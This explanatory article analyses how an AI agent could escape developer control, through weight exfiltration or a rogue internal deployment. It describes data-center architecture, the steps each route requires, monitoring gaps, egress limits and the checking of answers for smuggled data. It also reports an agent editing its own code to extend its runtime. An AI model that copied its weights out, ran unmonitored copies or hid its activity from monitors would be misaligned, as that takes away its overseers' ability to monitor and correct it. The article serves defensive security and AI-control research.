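# Rogue internal deployment and weight exfiltration: two ways an AI agent could escape its developer's control

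## How AI agents run inside a developer's data center, and what the two routes are

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop. A program gives the model a task, carries out the action the model proposes, and returns the result so the model can propose the next action. This repeats until the task is complete. AI companies run agents in their own data centers for jobs that include AI research, such as writing training code, running experiments, and reading the results. This work requires access that ordinary customers of the same model never get, including permission to run code on the company's network, large amounts of computing time and, for some experiments, the files that make up a model.

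Researchers distinguish two ways a developer could lose control of an AI agent. The first is weight exfiltration, which means copying the model's weights to computers outside the developer's systems. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model. When the model itself does the copying, this is usually called self-exfiltration. The second is a rogue internal deployment, in which a copy of the model runs on the developer's own computers but outside the monitoring and other safety measures that the developer applies to its models.

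An agent could take either route without hostile aims. In its *Alignment Risk Update: Claude Mythos Preview* (April 2026), which mainly covers the risks of using the model internally, Anthropic judged that any attempt by the model to exfiltrate itself would most likely be an extreme workaround for an obstacle in a long task. Anthropic also thought it at least somewhat plausible that the model would launch an unmonitored copy of itself just to get around a permission or a rate limit.

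### One task, three servers

Whether an agent can take either route depends on which machines it can reach. *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, divides an agent's work among three servers. The inference server holds the weights and turns incoming text into outgoing text. It probably needs specialized chips, and many services within the company share it. The scaffold server runs the scaffold, the program that keeps the agent's loop going. The execution server runs the agent's code, usually inside a sandbox, which limits the code's access to everything outside it.

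Suppose an employee wants to know whether a small language model learns better from filtered training data, and asks an agent to find out. The request goes to the scaffold server, which starts a new agent and assembles a first block of text from the employee's question, standing instructions and perhaps a few relevant documents. The scaffold sends this text to the inference server. The model replies in a fixed format so that the scaffold can pick out the actions in the reply. These might include an edit to a file, a command to run, a question for the employee (the agent then waits for the answer) or a statement that the task is complete.

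The reply might contain a script that trains two small models, one on each set of data, and a command to start it. Redwood Research considers this the natural place for a safety check, because the script is still only text and the scaffold can block it. The scaffold can send the proposed action to a second, weaker model that the company trusts more. Depending on the answer, it goes ahead, holds the action for a human to review, or discards it and obtains another. If the action passes, the script goes to the execution server, which runs it and returns whatever it prints, such as an error message or a table of results. The scaffold adds this output to the text so far and sends all of it to the inference server. The loop repeats until the task is done, and the employee then gets the answer.

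In this arrangement, an agent can write and run a lot of code without changing the code that runs the agent. To change the scaffold or the inference server by ordinary means, it has to propose an edit to the company's shared codebase, get the edit through review and wait for the company to deploy it, just as a human engineer does.

Redwood Research expects the three roles to run on separate computers even at a company that takes little care over security, because it is convenient to have one central scaffold service direct many execution machines. Some smaller setups are exceptions. Coding agents that people run on their own computers, such as Claude Code, keep the scaffold and the execution of commands on one machine. Sakana AI did the same with its automated research agent, the AI Scientist, and reported that the agent had edited its own code to give itself more running time. On other occasions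 the agent started too many processes, or filled the disk and crashed the computer. If the scaffold had run on a separate server, its time limits and disk would have been out of reach of the agent's code.

### Which machine is "the machine the AI is running on"?

Discussions of AI escape often refer to the server an agent runs on, which could mean any of three servers. The inference server does the calculation that produces the model's words, the scaffold server runs the loop that calls the model, and the execution server carries out the agent's commands. The execution server usually matters most for security, because the agent's commands can reach only what that machine can reach. The model's weights are used to produce every word, but this doesn't give the model a way to read them out. The inference server sends out text, which does nothing until a scaffold acts on it.

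When a Claude agent works on a customer's laptop, the inference happens in Anthropic's data center, on machines that hold the weights. The agent's commands run on the laptop, which can reach the data center only through the public interface that every customer uses. The agent could try to break in over the internet, but Redwood Research points out that it would have no advantage over any other outside hacker. If the same model's commands ran on a server inside the company's network, the agent would no longer be an outsider, even though the weights have not moved and the inference may run on the same chips.

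Research agents inside a company are likely to have more connections than the simple picture shows. Redwood Research's fuller version adds connections to the internet and to internal tools such as the company's chat, wikis and code repositories. It also lets the execution server query the inference server, because many AI research experiments involve querying a model. These connections are useful for the work, but they also expand the range of systems an agent's code can reach.

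### Job queues and direct access to weights

Training runs need many processors for a limited time, and a machine reserved for a single agent would sit idle between experiments. Redwood Research therefore suspects that companies will often have their agents submit jobs to a queue. Slurm, a widely used program for managing such queues, starts each job on a shared cluster of machines when enough processors are free. Redwood reasons that once agents supply research labor cheaply, computing time becomes scarcer than labor, so a company gains by keeping its processors busy even if that makes its agents' work a little more awkward.

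In the example, the agent sends its script to a queue, so the script runs outside the agent's own sandbox. The agent requests, say, eight processors when it submits the script, and collects the output some hours later. "The execution server" is whichever machines the queue assigns, so how well the company has confined the agent depends on what a submitted job can do on those machines.

Many experiments need only a large model's answers, and for those the shared inference server works better than a private copy of the weights. The agent doesn't have to set up its own inference, and the company saves computing time by batching the agent's queries with everyone else's. Because the company runs the server, it can also add any monitoring it likes. Redwood Research compares this to the way a company can monitor its human staff's use of a model.

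Other experiments cannot work that way. Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, changes the weights, so the job that does it must be able to read and write them. Research into a model's internal workings needs the intermediate numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, which an ordinary text interface does not return. Redwood Research accepts that placing weights on the execution server is probably necessary for some of the research that agents will do. This creates a serious risk, because any human or agent with access to both the weights and the processors can by default run the model however they like. The risk is much smaller for an old or very small model than for the company's best one.

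### Rogue deployments, external and internal

Buck Shlegeris introduced the term "rogue deployment" in June 2024, in Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*. He defined it as a deployment of a model without the safety measures. A deployment here is any running use of the model, including use by the developer's own staff. The safety measures are whatever the developer applies to all its deployments to prevent harm, such as a monitor that reads each agent's actions and the security around the weights.

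Shlegeris used "catastrophe" only for the final harm, such as a war or a seizure of power. A rogue deployment comes earlier. Something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, an unsupervised copy of the model starts to run, and that copy then does the damage. He drew this distinction because an AI not wildly more capable than people would need a large number of actions to cause a catastrophe, and the safety measures could catch it at any of them. But starting a rogue deployment may take very few actions, and the measures do not cover what the copy does afterward.

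In an external rogue deployment, the weights leave the data center and the model runs on hardware that the developer does not control, where its new operator can also remove its safety training by training it further. Stealing the weights and deploying the model are separate steps, because the weights do nothing until they are run. In Anthropic's description of the full sequence, its model copies its own weights or another model's to an outside server, sets up a scaffold there, and then pays for or steals enough computing power to keep running.

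In a rogue internal deployment, the model runs inside the developer's data center. Anthropic distinguishes two forms. In the first, the agent runs a complete instance with its own processors and its own copy of the weights, so it has rebuilt small versions of all three servers. In the second, the only unauthorized part is a client, a program with specially privileged access to the company's inference service, and the company's own servers still produce the replies. The weights stay inside the data center in both forms. There are also mixed cases, in which the agent's program runs inside the company but the model that answers it runs on another service.

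The Redwood Research essay also covers rogue deployments started by people. Employees might run the model in unauthorized ways for gain, as part of a power struggle, or to avoid the effort of following safety steps. Outside hackers who break in but cannot get the weights out can run the model where it is and control it remotely, which gives them most of what a stolen copy would.

Other organizations define the term differently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an outside evaluator's assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously "without human knowledge or permission." This definition and Shlegeris's usually cover the same events, but not always. An employee who knowingly turns off a monitor to save time has created a rogue deployment in Shlegeris's sense, but hardly in METR's, because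 a human knows about it. An agent that starts ten more agents through the ordinary, monitored service, without anyone noticing or agreeing, has created one only in METR's sense. Shlegeris's definition seems better for judging safeguards because it depends on whether they apply.

Anthropic's version of rogue internal deployment concerns an instance with "reduced safeguards" that runs unmonitored for a sustained period. Anthropic covers rogue deployments that last less than a few days under targeted sabotage of safety research. Its April document listed self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment as two of six separate pathways to harm. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways and still separates these two, according to the blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026).

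### Sandbox escapes, and harm under working safeguards

A sandbox escape is less serious than a rogue deployment, although news of the two can sound the same. In a sandbox escape, the agent's code reaches systems outside its permitted environment, but the model continues to run on the developer's inference servers and no new copy of it exists. Every further decision still passes through the company's scaffold, where a monitor can read it, and the company can stop the agent by stopping the loop. Programs the agent has left on other machines may keep running, but without the model directing them.

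Anthropic runs its models' actions inside sandboxes during training and evaluation, but acknowledges that a misconfigured sandbox may sometimes let an attacker as competent as Mythos Preview escape. Its example of a serious escape is one that would let the model run jobs on the company's clusters. If one of those jobs is an unmonitored copy of the model, the escape becomes a rogue internal deployment.

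An AI could also do harm with every safeguard switched on. Shlegeris gives examples in the Redwood Research essay. Someone might find a jailbreak, an input that defeats a model's safety behavior, strong enough to make the monitor approve everything for a long time. The model might reason in a code that neither people nor monitors can detect. Or it might introduce well-chosen errors into intelligence analyses or safety research, each too small to attract attention. Four of the six pathways in Anthropic's April document also don't require a second copy of the model: doing deliberately poor work on safety research, sabotaging it in targeted ways, planting hidden weaknesses in code for a later model to use, and corrupting the training data for the company's next models.

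Shlegeris's argument assumes that causing a catastrophe takes many actions. Corrupting training data to sabotage a successor model might take only a few, and he called this the most compelling counterexample he had heard.

Shlegeris still recommended that developers make their case for safety in two parts, by showing that while the safety measures are in place, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will begin. Companies tend to leave preventing rogue deployments to their security staff. He thought that safety researchers should take responsibility for this as well, since an AI secretly working against its developer would quite likely choose a rogue deployment as its best strategy.

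### The dispute over "absent"

The definition depends on the word "absent," and in the comments on the essay Joe Collman objected that absence is hard to tell from failure. If one safety measure fails unnoticed while all the others work, that is apparently not a rogue deployment when the designers specified the measure badly, but perhaps it is when the AI subverted it. Yet a long-lasting jailbreak of the monitor also subverts a safety measure, and Shlegeris had classified that as a catastrophe without a rogue deployment. Collman wanted to distinguish whether a safety measure appears to be in effect, whether it is running as its designers intended, and whether it is providing the safety they wanted from it.

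Shlegeris replied that the failure of a single measure did not count as a rogue deployment. His test was whether the model had ended up running in a fundamentally different system architecture from the one its developers designed. By that test, the jailbreak is not a rogue deployment, because the monitor still sits between the inference server and the execution server and reads every action, even if its judgments have become useless. An agent that writes its own loop on a machine with weights and processors does create a rogue deployment, because it has clearly built a different system.

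The architectural test works less well for intermediate cases. Suppose an agent gets a one-line change into the scaffold's settings that stops the scaffold from calling the monitor. The arrangement of the three servers doesn't change. This looks like a rogue deployment under the original definition, because a safety measure is now absent. Under the architectural test, the answer depends on how broadly one interprets "fundamentally." Anthropic's phrase "reduced safeguards" would cover the case more easily, but it is vaguer about how much reduction is enough.

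Collman found the reply clarifying but kept part of his objection. He argued that whether the AI builds a new system or quietly disables part of the old one, it ends up free to take the many suspicious actions that a catastrophe probably requires. He also doubted that a company that had reliably prevented rogue deployments could count on catching everything else. A hundred suspicious actions give the company a hundred chances to catch the AI only if the monitor's mistakes are independent, because whatever makes the monitor miss the first action could also make it miss the rest.

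## The steps each route requires

Each route requires several steps, and a developer can stop the escape by reliably blocking any essential one. Both routes begin with an agent whose code runs on the developer's network. To exfiltrate weights, the agent must then get a very large file out of the data center. A rogue internal deployment instead requires it to keep a running program hidden inside the data center.

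Analysts have worked out these steps mainly from the design of the systems, because they have no completed escapes to study. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had already broken into other organizations' systems and broken out of their own restricted environments, but he classed full escape and insider infiltration as still hypothetical.

### Weight exfiltration

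An agent first needs access to the weights. In the simplest case, the developer has put them on the execution server for the agent's research, so the agent's code can already read them. If only the inference server holds them, the agent could send commands that break into that server, or get a change into the company's shared code that makes the server send the weights to another machine. Redwood Research thinks a company can prevent the break-in fairly easily by restricting the connections between the two servers. It thinks changing code or infrastructure is probably the best strategy for an agent without help from employees, at least in a company where AIs do most of the work.

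Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, and it separates parts of its network by sensitivity. People review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, and a Claude model checks proposed changes for security holes and for differences between a change's description and what it does. Where appropriate, automatic tests also check that machines meant to be isolated from each other still cannot exchange traffic.

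Next, the weights have to leave the data center. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models theft by a skilled, persistent attacker who already controls an inference server and can read the unencrypted weights. Even then, the attacker has to send out far more data than a thief of customer records would. The paper assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so an attacker who loses the connection halfway gains little.

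Anthropic's weights run to several terabytes, and the company uses egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave its sensitive environments. A theft takes longer if the file is larger or the limit is lower. Redwood Research says an agent might need the internet for its research, but it is hard to see why it would need enough upload capacity to send out a model. Inference servers have no reason to open outgoing connections. An agent might get around a block on those connections by sending the weights from the inference server to the scaffold server, which may have its own internet connection.

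Weights can also get out in less direct ways. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how an attacker could hide data in a model's ordinary answers, for example in the choice of synonyms or punctuation, for someone outside to decode later. It also covers the machines developers use to build software and fine-tune models. Someone with valid credentials could copy a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to outside cloud storage. A fine-tuning job on a shared cluster might also accidentally save weights where anyone can read them. Anthropic tries to prevent copying to outside cloud storage with technical controls that stop its systems from writing weights to storage beyond its security perimeter.

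The agent also needs somewhere to send the file. Buck Shlegeris said in the Redwood Research post on agent architecture that he had no outside server ready to receive a giant file. An agent would have to rent or break into one, which would add a step to complete before anyone notices.

Once the weights are outside, running them requires suitable hardware, which someone has to pay for or steal. In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw a substantial chance that an escaped copy would shut down for lack of money or because of technical errors, even if nobody tried to stop it, and counted this as a separate, weak reason for reassurance. Its April document on Claude Mythos Preview no longer listed this reason separately, although Anthropic still thought that running a self-sufficient operation undetected was likely near or beyond the model's limits. Failure at this stage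 would not undo the harm, because the weights might still be on a badly secured server where criminals could steal them.

Finally, the agent needs enough time before the developer discovers the attempt. Anthropic expected Opus 4.6 to need fairly few actions to start an exfiltration, but expected those actions to look highly suspicious. It also thought the model would probably reveal its plan in its written reasoning and fail visibly more often than it succeeded. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic downgraded internal monitoring from a moderate to a weak source of reassurance about this route. Detecting a successful copy quickly could still significantly reduce its impact.

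In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) doubted that Anthropic would notice in time. He pointed to an evaluation in which the company's models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times. These cases included three hacks of real websites, and Anthropic found the problem only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI. Open internet access is only one step of weight exfiltration, since it doesn't give an agent in a test sandbox access to the weights. But the episode weakens any argument that relies on the developer seeing each step as it happens.

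### Rogue internal deployment

A rogue internal deployment needs a place to run, so the agent has to start a job or take over one already running. A research agent may start jobs as part of its normal work. Shlegeris gives the example of an agent that has permission to use processors for a fine-tuning run but instead uses them to run an unauthorized copy of the model. An agent in a training or evaluation sandbox has to take more steps, because Anthropic does not intend these sandboxes to have general access to its computing clusters.

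The job then needs a model to direct it. It can load a copy of the weights, or send text to an inference server and act on the replies. Redwood Research estimates that about twenty lines of simple Python might be enough to launch a dangerous rogue deployment if the agent already has the weights and is working in a notebook (an interactive program for running code).

The job also has to go unnoticed when it starts and while it runs. At Anthropic, an agent would have to get past the employees who use and check its work, automated monitors that review records of agent activity afterward, and checks on proposed code changes. A copy that runs for months would also have to get past safeguards that the company adds later. Anthropic expects these later safeguards to be harder to bypass, and each attempt to bypass them gives the company another chance to discover the copy.

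The last requirement is continued processor time. Hardware that can run a large model is valuable, and a hidden job competes for it with authorized work. Anthropic says many of its employees could notice and investigate unwanted use of its processors in the course of their work, but it considers this only a weak source of reassurance. The chance of detection depends largely on the size of the hidden job.

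Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, calls launching a rogue deployment fundamentally very simple. But in its February report, Anthropic rated a persistent rogue internal deployment as highly complex and thought it would require misaligned actions moderately often. It rated self-exfiltration as equally complex but thought that the initial copying, at least, would require misaligned actions only infrequently. Once outside, the model would have to take them moderately often to keep itself running.

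The two descriptions cover different parts of the route. Shlegeris's example begins after the agent has obtained weights and processors, and ends when the unauthorized copy starts to run. Anthropic's description begins with an agent under ordinary safeguards and includes a long period in which the agent secretly does useful work. Both can be right if most of the difficulty is in getting access and staying hidden, and very little is in starting the copy.

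The table below compares the steps. The controls it lists come mainly from Anthropic's account of its own security and from Redwood Research's analysis, so another company may have fewer of them.

| Route | Step | Machines involved | What normally blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight exfiltration | Get access to the weights | Inference server, or execution server if it has a copy | Approval by a second employee, separate networks, code review |
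| Weight exfiltration | Open a large enough outbound connection | Execution, scaffold or inference server | Egress limits, no outgoing connections from inference servers, restrictions on cloud storage |
| Weight exfiltration | Find somewhere to send the file | A server outside the company | The difficulty of obtaining one unnoticed |
| Weight exfiltration | Obtain hardware and money | Computers outside the company | Cost and technical difficulty |
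| Weight exfiltration | Finish before discovery | Every company server the agent uses | Monitoring of agents and network traffic |
| Rogue internal deployment | Start or take over a job | Execution server or job queue | Sandboxes, limits on who can submit jobs |
| Rogue internal deployment | Reach the weights or an inference server | Execution server and inference server | Keeping weights off execution servers, access controls on inference |
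| Rogue internal deployment | Hide the job | Execution server, plus the inference or scaffold server in some forms | Monitoring of agents and model queries, code review |
| Rogue internal deployment | Keep getting processor time | Execution server, or the shared inference server | Staff who notice unexplained use, job tracking |

Egress limits appear only in the rows on weight exfiltration, because the internal route doesn't require moving the weights out of the data center. The table omits some of Anthropic's other security controls: hardware keys for logging in, a list of approved devices, and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. These make it harder for an outsider to get into the network, but they probably do much less against an agent whose commands already run inside it.

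An agent might also use a rogue internal deployment to gain the freedom it needs to exfiltrate weights. In February, Anthropic thought that a rogue internal deployment would pose a significant risk only if the model could operate effectively for an extended time, partly because the most likely forms would not make the weights much easier to steal. In April, it was more concerned that a copy would quickly do something very damaging, such as exfiltrating weights or tampering with part of the monitoring system. It considered this the main remaining risk because it thought its monitors would be somewhat likely to catch an attempted rogue deployment before the copy could do serious harm.

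### Three forms of the internal route

An agent could set up a rogue internal deployment in three main ways. They differ in where the model runs, and this determines what evidence the developer could see.

In the form of rogue internal deployment that Redwood Research finds easiest to imagine, the agent writes its own loop on the execution server and uses the processors there to run a model whose weights it can already read. Suppose a company gives an agent eight processors and a copy of a large model to fine-tune. The agent's script could fine-tune the model part of the time and run it as an unsupervised agent the rest of the time. The model's inputs and outputs would never pass through the company's inference server or its scaffold, so a monitor at either place would miss them.

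The developer could still examine the script before it ran, or notice that the job used its processors in an unexpected way. But the job is authorized, and heavy processor use is normal for fine-tuning. Code review may also be weaker here. Anthropic's reviewed codebases include the large majority of the important code used directly for model development or infrastructure, but only some of its research code.

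An agent without the weights could instead write an unauthorized scaffold on the execution server and have it query the shared inference server. Redwood Research considers this easier to prevent because the company can monitor queries to its own server for signs of an agent at work. An experiment that tests a model might send thousands of similar questions, whereas an agent loop is more likely to send a growing history of commands and results and get back another command each time. Redwood Research claims only that basic monitoring should catch blatant cases. An agent that disguised its loop as an experiment would be harder to find, especially if its assigned work already involved many queries.

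Anthropic says that many employees might notice unwanted processor use, but only a moderate number might notice a large volume of unwanted traffic from a program with privileged access to its models. This need not conflict with Redwood Research's argument, which concerns what the traffic contains, not how much of a resource the rogue copy uses. An unauthorized scaffold needs few processors of its own because the shared server does the calculation, so it may leave little trace in a check of running jobs. The company has a better chance of finding it by reading the queries.

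That chance depends on the monitor seeing the queries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found two gaps in Anthropic's internal monitoring during a pilot assessment. The monitoring did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code, and it missed all calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its work. An unauthorized scaffold could have gone unmonitored because of the first gap. The paper adds that developers do not disclose what fraction of their internal agent activity they monitor, so outsiders cannot tell how often the advantage of a shared inference server exists.

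Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* said the company had since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its frontier models. That monitoring happens offline, after the agent has acted, so it can reveal a rogue deployment but doesn't stop one from starting. The company was also building controls into its internal inference service so that employees could not accidentally run agents with weaker safeguards. Such controls might also obstruct an agent's unauthorized scaffold, because in both cases the service would have to answer requests from a program that lacks the usual protections.

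The agent could also compromise one of the company's internal services. For example, it might change the scaffold server to let some agents run without a monitor, or change the inference server to stop recording certain requests. It would not need its own copy of the weights or a suspicious new job, because the company's machines would run the model. After the change takes effect, the unauthorized agent's traffic and processor use could look much like other users'.

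This form is probably the hardest to notice once it is running, but the developer has a good chance of catching it earlier because changes to a service normally have to pass code review. Anthropic reviews security-related code much more consistently than code for early-stage research. An agent that exploited a flaw in the service itself could avoid that review, and the company would then have to rely on security monitoring to detect the intrusion.

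The unauthorized scaffold seems the easiest form of rogue internal deployment to detect, as long as someone monitors the shared inference server. A loop on local weights avoids that monitoring, so the developer has to find it through the job's code or processor use. A compromised service may avoid both kinds of check, but the agent needs more skill or luck to create one.

### Don't both routes need the weights?

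One could object that the internal route should be no easier than weight exfiltration, because a model can't run anywhere without its weights. If the weights are on the inference server, an agent that wants to run them on the execution server has to get them out first, which appears to be the same problem an exfiltrating agent faces. If the agent tries to build its scaffold inside the inference server instead, the company could block the connection between the two servers, just as it could block a connection to the internet.

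Which route is easier to start depends on where the weights are and what the agent can already do with them. If the weights are on the execution server because the agent is fine-tuning the model or studying its internal workings, the company has already done the hardest step the routes share, which is getting access to the weights. To exfiltrate them, the agent still needs an outbound connection, somewhere to send them and hardware outside the company. To run them internally, it needs only processors, which it already has for its research, and a way to keep the job from attracting attention. In this case the internal route is easier to start, and a limit on outbound traffic would not stop it.

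If the weights stay on the inference server but the agent's code can send queries to it, the agent can run an unauthorized scaffold without obtaining the weights, just as a customer can use Claude without having the file. Only exfiltration requires the agent to obtain them. The agent doesn't have to break into the inference server to run the scaffold, because the company allows its experiments to use the service. However, the company can read the queries, so the agent has to conceal them.

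The objection is strongest when the weights stay on the inference server and the agent has no useful access to that server beyond its own supervised loop. To run an independent copy, the agent would have to break into the server or alter the code that controls it, and an exfiltrating agent would have to do much the same. The internal route would still avoid the outbound transfer. A data center has to move weights between its own machines, for instance to load a model onto a new server, so an internal copy might attract less attention than a transfer to an outside address. This advantage is not certain, because Anthropic says it limits and monitors traffic between clusters as well as to the internet, and a company could restrict internal weight transfers quite tightly.

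The choice of model weights the agent can read also matters. If it can read only those of a small or old model, a rogue deployment may be easy to start, but the model may not be capable enough to stay hidden for long.

Shlegeris also made his concern conditional, writing in the Redwood Research essay that whether rogue internal deployments are a problem depends on the kind of interface the AIs need to do their work. He thought they were probably a big problem if the AIs do a lot of research with direct access to weights. If AIs had full access to weights and plenty of computing time, he wrote, it would be very hard to confidently rule out rogue internal deployments with a simple monitoring scheme. He was unsure how much it would cost a company to insist on careful monitoring for every internal use of its models.

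### Employees and outside hackers on the same routes

People can follow these steps too, and some start with advantages an agent lacks. Shlegeris notes that insiders, outside hackers and AIs working against their developer may cooperate, and thinks spies inside a company would very likely work with people outside it.

An employee may already have permission to start jobs, a legitimate reason to use weights, and the trust of colleagues who approve requests. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives the example of an insider who takes control of a well-behaved AI and hands its weights to a foreign government. The insider could instead use the internal route, removing the model's safety filters and persuading it to organize a large cyberattack. Researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" versions, which lack the guardrails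 of the public ones, so an insider might not need to remove the filters.

A person can also carry the weights out on a storage device. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* excludes this possibility by assuming that the attacker is not physically present and can't copy the weights to a USB drive. Copying the weights this way requires no outbound connection, so an egress limit does not prevent it. The developer has to control who can read the weights or what leaves the building. An agent can use this method only if it persuades or deceives a person into helping.

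Requiring a second employee to approve access makes it harder for one insider to act alone. It helps less when two people cooperate, or when an approver trusts a colleague too much to look closely. For the internal route, the scope of the approval also matters, because an employee who gets access for a real experiment might later use the same weights and processors for something else. A rogue agent on a fine-tuning job would do nearly the same thing.

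Outside hackers first have to get into the network, which many standard security measures aim to prevent. Anthropic rejects requests for sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid, so a thief cannot use stolen credentials from elsewhere. It also makes people with privileged cloud access log in again every hour, which limits how long stolen access is useful.

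Hackers who get past these defenses but cannot remove the weights can still run the model in place and control it remotely. Their instructions and the model's answers are very small compared with several terabytes of weights, so an egress limit designed to stop the weights might not slow them down. But they need the company's processors, and they lose access if the company finds and stops the job.

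Public reports describe milder cases of people using a model without taking its weights. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* relays a Bloomberg report that an outside group may have accessed Claude Mythos through a contractor's environment. Anthropic reportedly said it was investigating and had no evidence that its core systems had been breached. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential for sending requests to public models. Neither account shows that anyone ran a model outside the developer's safeguards, so these are probably cases of unauthorized access, not rogue deployment. They still show how outsiders may be able to get something valuable without the weights.

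Because AIs, insiders and hackers need many of the same things, one set of defenses can work against all of them. Shlegeris suggested that defenses against rogue insiders and outside attackers might mostly be enough against AIs of roughly human ability. A company that doesn't believe its models would plot against it could still have good reasons to adopt those defenses.

How much this helps depends on which insiders the company has prepared for. Anthropic designed its weight security program to stop unsophisticated insiders and most non-state attackers. The program does not cover highly capable state attackers or "sophisticated insiders," whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic presumably had people in mind, but a research agent that fine-tunes a large model would have the same kind of access.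 The company acknowledges that it occasionally gives Mythos Preview relatively sensitive access, and that this increases the risk of exposing sensitive data.

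## Limits on outbound data

Because model weights take up terabytes, an attacker who can already read them still needs time to send them out. That time depends on three quantities:

*transfer time in days = file size ÷ (data leaving per day × fraction of that data the attacker can use)*

Suppose the weights take up 4 terabytes (TB) and the data center sends out 1 TB a day. An attacker who could use all of that traffic would need four days to transfer the weights, but one who could use only 1% of it without anyone noticing would need 400 days. Compressing the weights would shorten the transfer, though the developer can lengthen it by capping outbound data or by inspecting that data so that less of it can carry anything hidden.

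A cap is easiest to set on the machines where a research agent's code runs. If the developer capped uploads from those machines at 1 gigabyte (GB) a day, the agent would need about 11 years to send out the same 4 TB file, even if it used the whole allowance. Inference servers are harder to restrict because they have to send answers to customers. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, normal traffic in and out of a provider's data centers often amounts to hundreds of gigabytes a day.

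### Can a model's answers take up less space than its weights?

In February 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed capping the total amount of data that the inference servers could ever send out. The cap would be so low that an attacker who controlled every server could not extract the weights, but customers would still get their answers. This works only if all of a model's answers together take up less space than its weights.

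Greenblatt thought they might, because of how companies divide their spending. Under the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe the best balance between a model's size and its training data, a model has about one parameter (one of the numbers in its weights) for every 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A company that expected its best model to process vastly more text in use than in training would probably do better to spend more on training a better model. He therefore expected the model to process at most about 100 times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps fewer. Many of those tokens would be text that the model reads, which never has to leave the data center. The argument is weaker for a company's cheaper models, which generate much more text for their size.

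He also proposed compressing the answers before they leave. The developer trains a weaker model, one whose theft it could tolerate, to imitate the stronger one, and keeps copies of the weaker model both inside and outside the protected data center. When the stronger model writes an answer, the data center sends out only the information that the weaker model needs to reconstruct it. A token that the weaker model would have predicted with near certainty takes almost no data to send, while a surprising one takes more. The outside copy then turns this information back into text for the customer. The stronger model's reasoning and any drafts it rejects can usually stay inside.

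Greenblatt compared the size of a hypothetical GPT-6's weights with the size of its output. He took GPT-4's weights to be about 1 TB and assumed that each generation would be ten times larger, which gave 100 TB, or 10¹⁴ bytes. He then supposed that the model wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, a total of 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up about 10¹³ bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

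That margin depends heavily on the compression. In an experiment for the post, Fabien Roger used a small model to compress a larger model's answers to less than 1 bit per token. The results suggested that reaching 0.1 bits per token was unlikely without further measures, such as training the large model to write more predictably. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 10¹⁴ bytes, the same as the weights, leaving no margin.

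Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that a developer could fairly cheaply compress answers and restrict uploads enough to stop attackers from extracting the weights, unless they got past the data center's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that these measures would be a useful line of defense even without a strong guarantee. He added that he was not a security expert and that the answer depended a lot on figures only AI companies have.

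### The same comparison with 2026 figures

Anthropic's weights run to several terabytes, far below the 100 TB in Greenblatt's example. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in January 2026, bases its estimates on a model of similar size, with 1.8 trillion parameters that take up 3.6 TB at two bytes each. The paper assumes that 100 million people each receive ten pages of text, or about 5,000 words, from the model every day. At Greenblatt's rate of roughly ten tokens for every seven words, that makes about 700 billion tokens a day and 130 trillion in six months.

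| | Greenblatt's 2024 example | Estimate from 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 100 TB | 3.6 TB |
| Tokens written | 800 trillion | 130 trillion in six months |
| Size of the answers at 0.1 bits per token | 10 TB | 1.6 TB |
| Size of the answers at 1 bit per token | 100 TB | 16 TB |
| Weights compared with answers at 0.1 bits | 10 times larger | About 2 times larger |
| Weights compared with answers at 1 bit | Equal | Less than a quarter of the size |

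The original ratio no longer holds with these figures. Even with the compression Greenblatt hoped for, about a year of use would produce nearly as much data as the weights contain. With the compression Roger's experiment achieved, six months of answers would take up more than four times as much space as the weights.

The right-hand column is a rough estimate because it relies on the paper's assumptions about a model like GPT-4, not on measured traffic in 2026. A company's largest model may write less than this if most customers use smaller, cheaper ones. It may also write far more, because a coding agent can easily produce more than ten pages a day and its commands have to reach the customer's computer. Models also write a growing amount of text while reasoning, but this affects the estimate less because most of that text can stay in the data center.

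A lifetime cap therefore looks unlikely to guarantee the security of a model of several terabytes. Greenblatt's more modest claim is more plausible. If the answers take up only a few times more space than the weights, an attacker who uses them to smuggle out the weights has to take over a large share of the traffic for a long time. Greenblatt thought this would be hard to hide, partly because customers read the answers and would notice if they became strange.

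### Checking answers for smuggled data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a way to limit how much data an attacker can hide in the wording of a model's answers. The method relies on a model's choice of words being largely repeatable. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value, called a seed. If the developer reruns the same model with the same seed and preceding text, it should nearly always get the same token, though small rounding differences between runs occasionally change the result.

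In the proposed system, the developer records every prompt and answer along with the seed. An isolated server then re-runs a random sample of these records on a trusted copy of the model. It can pass the whole text through the model at once, which is faster than generating the answer again, and check at each position whether an untampered run could plausibly have produced that token.

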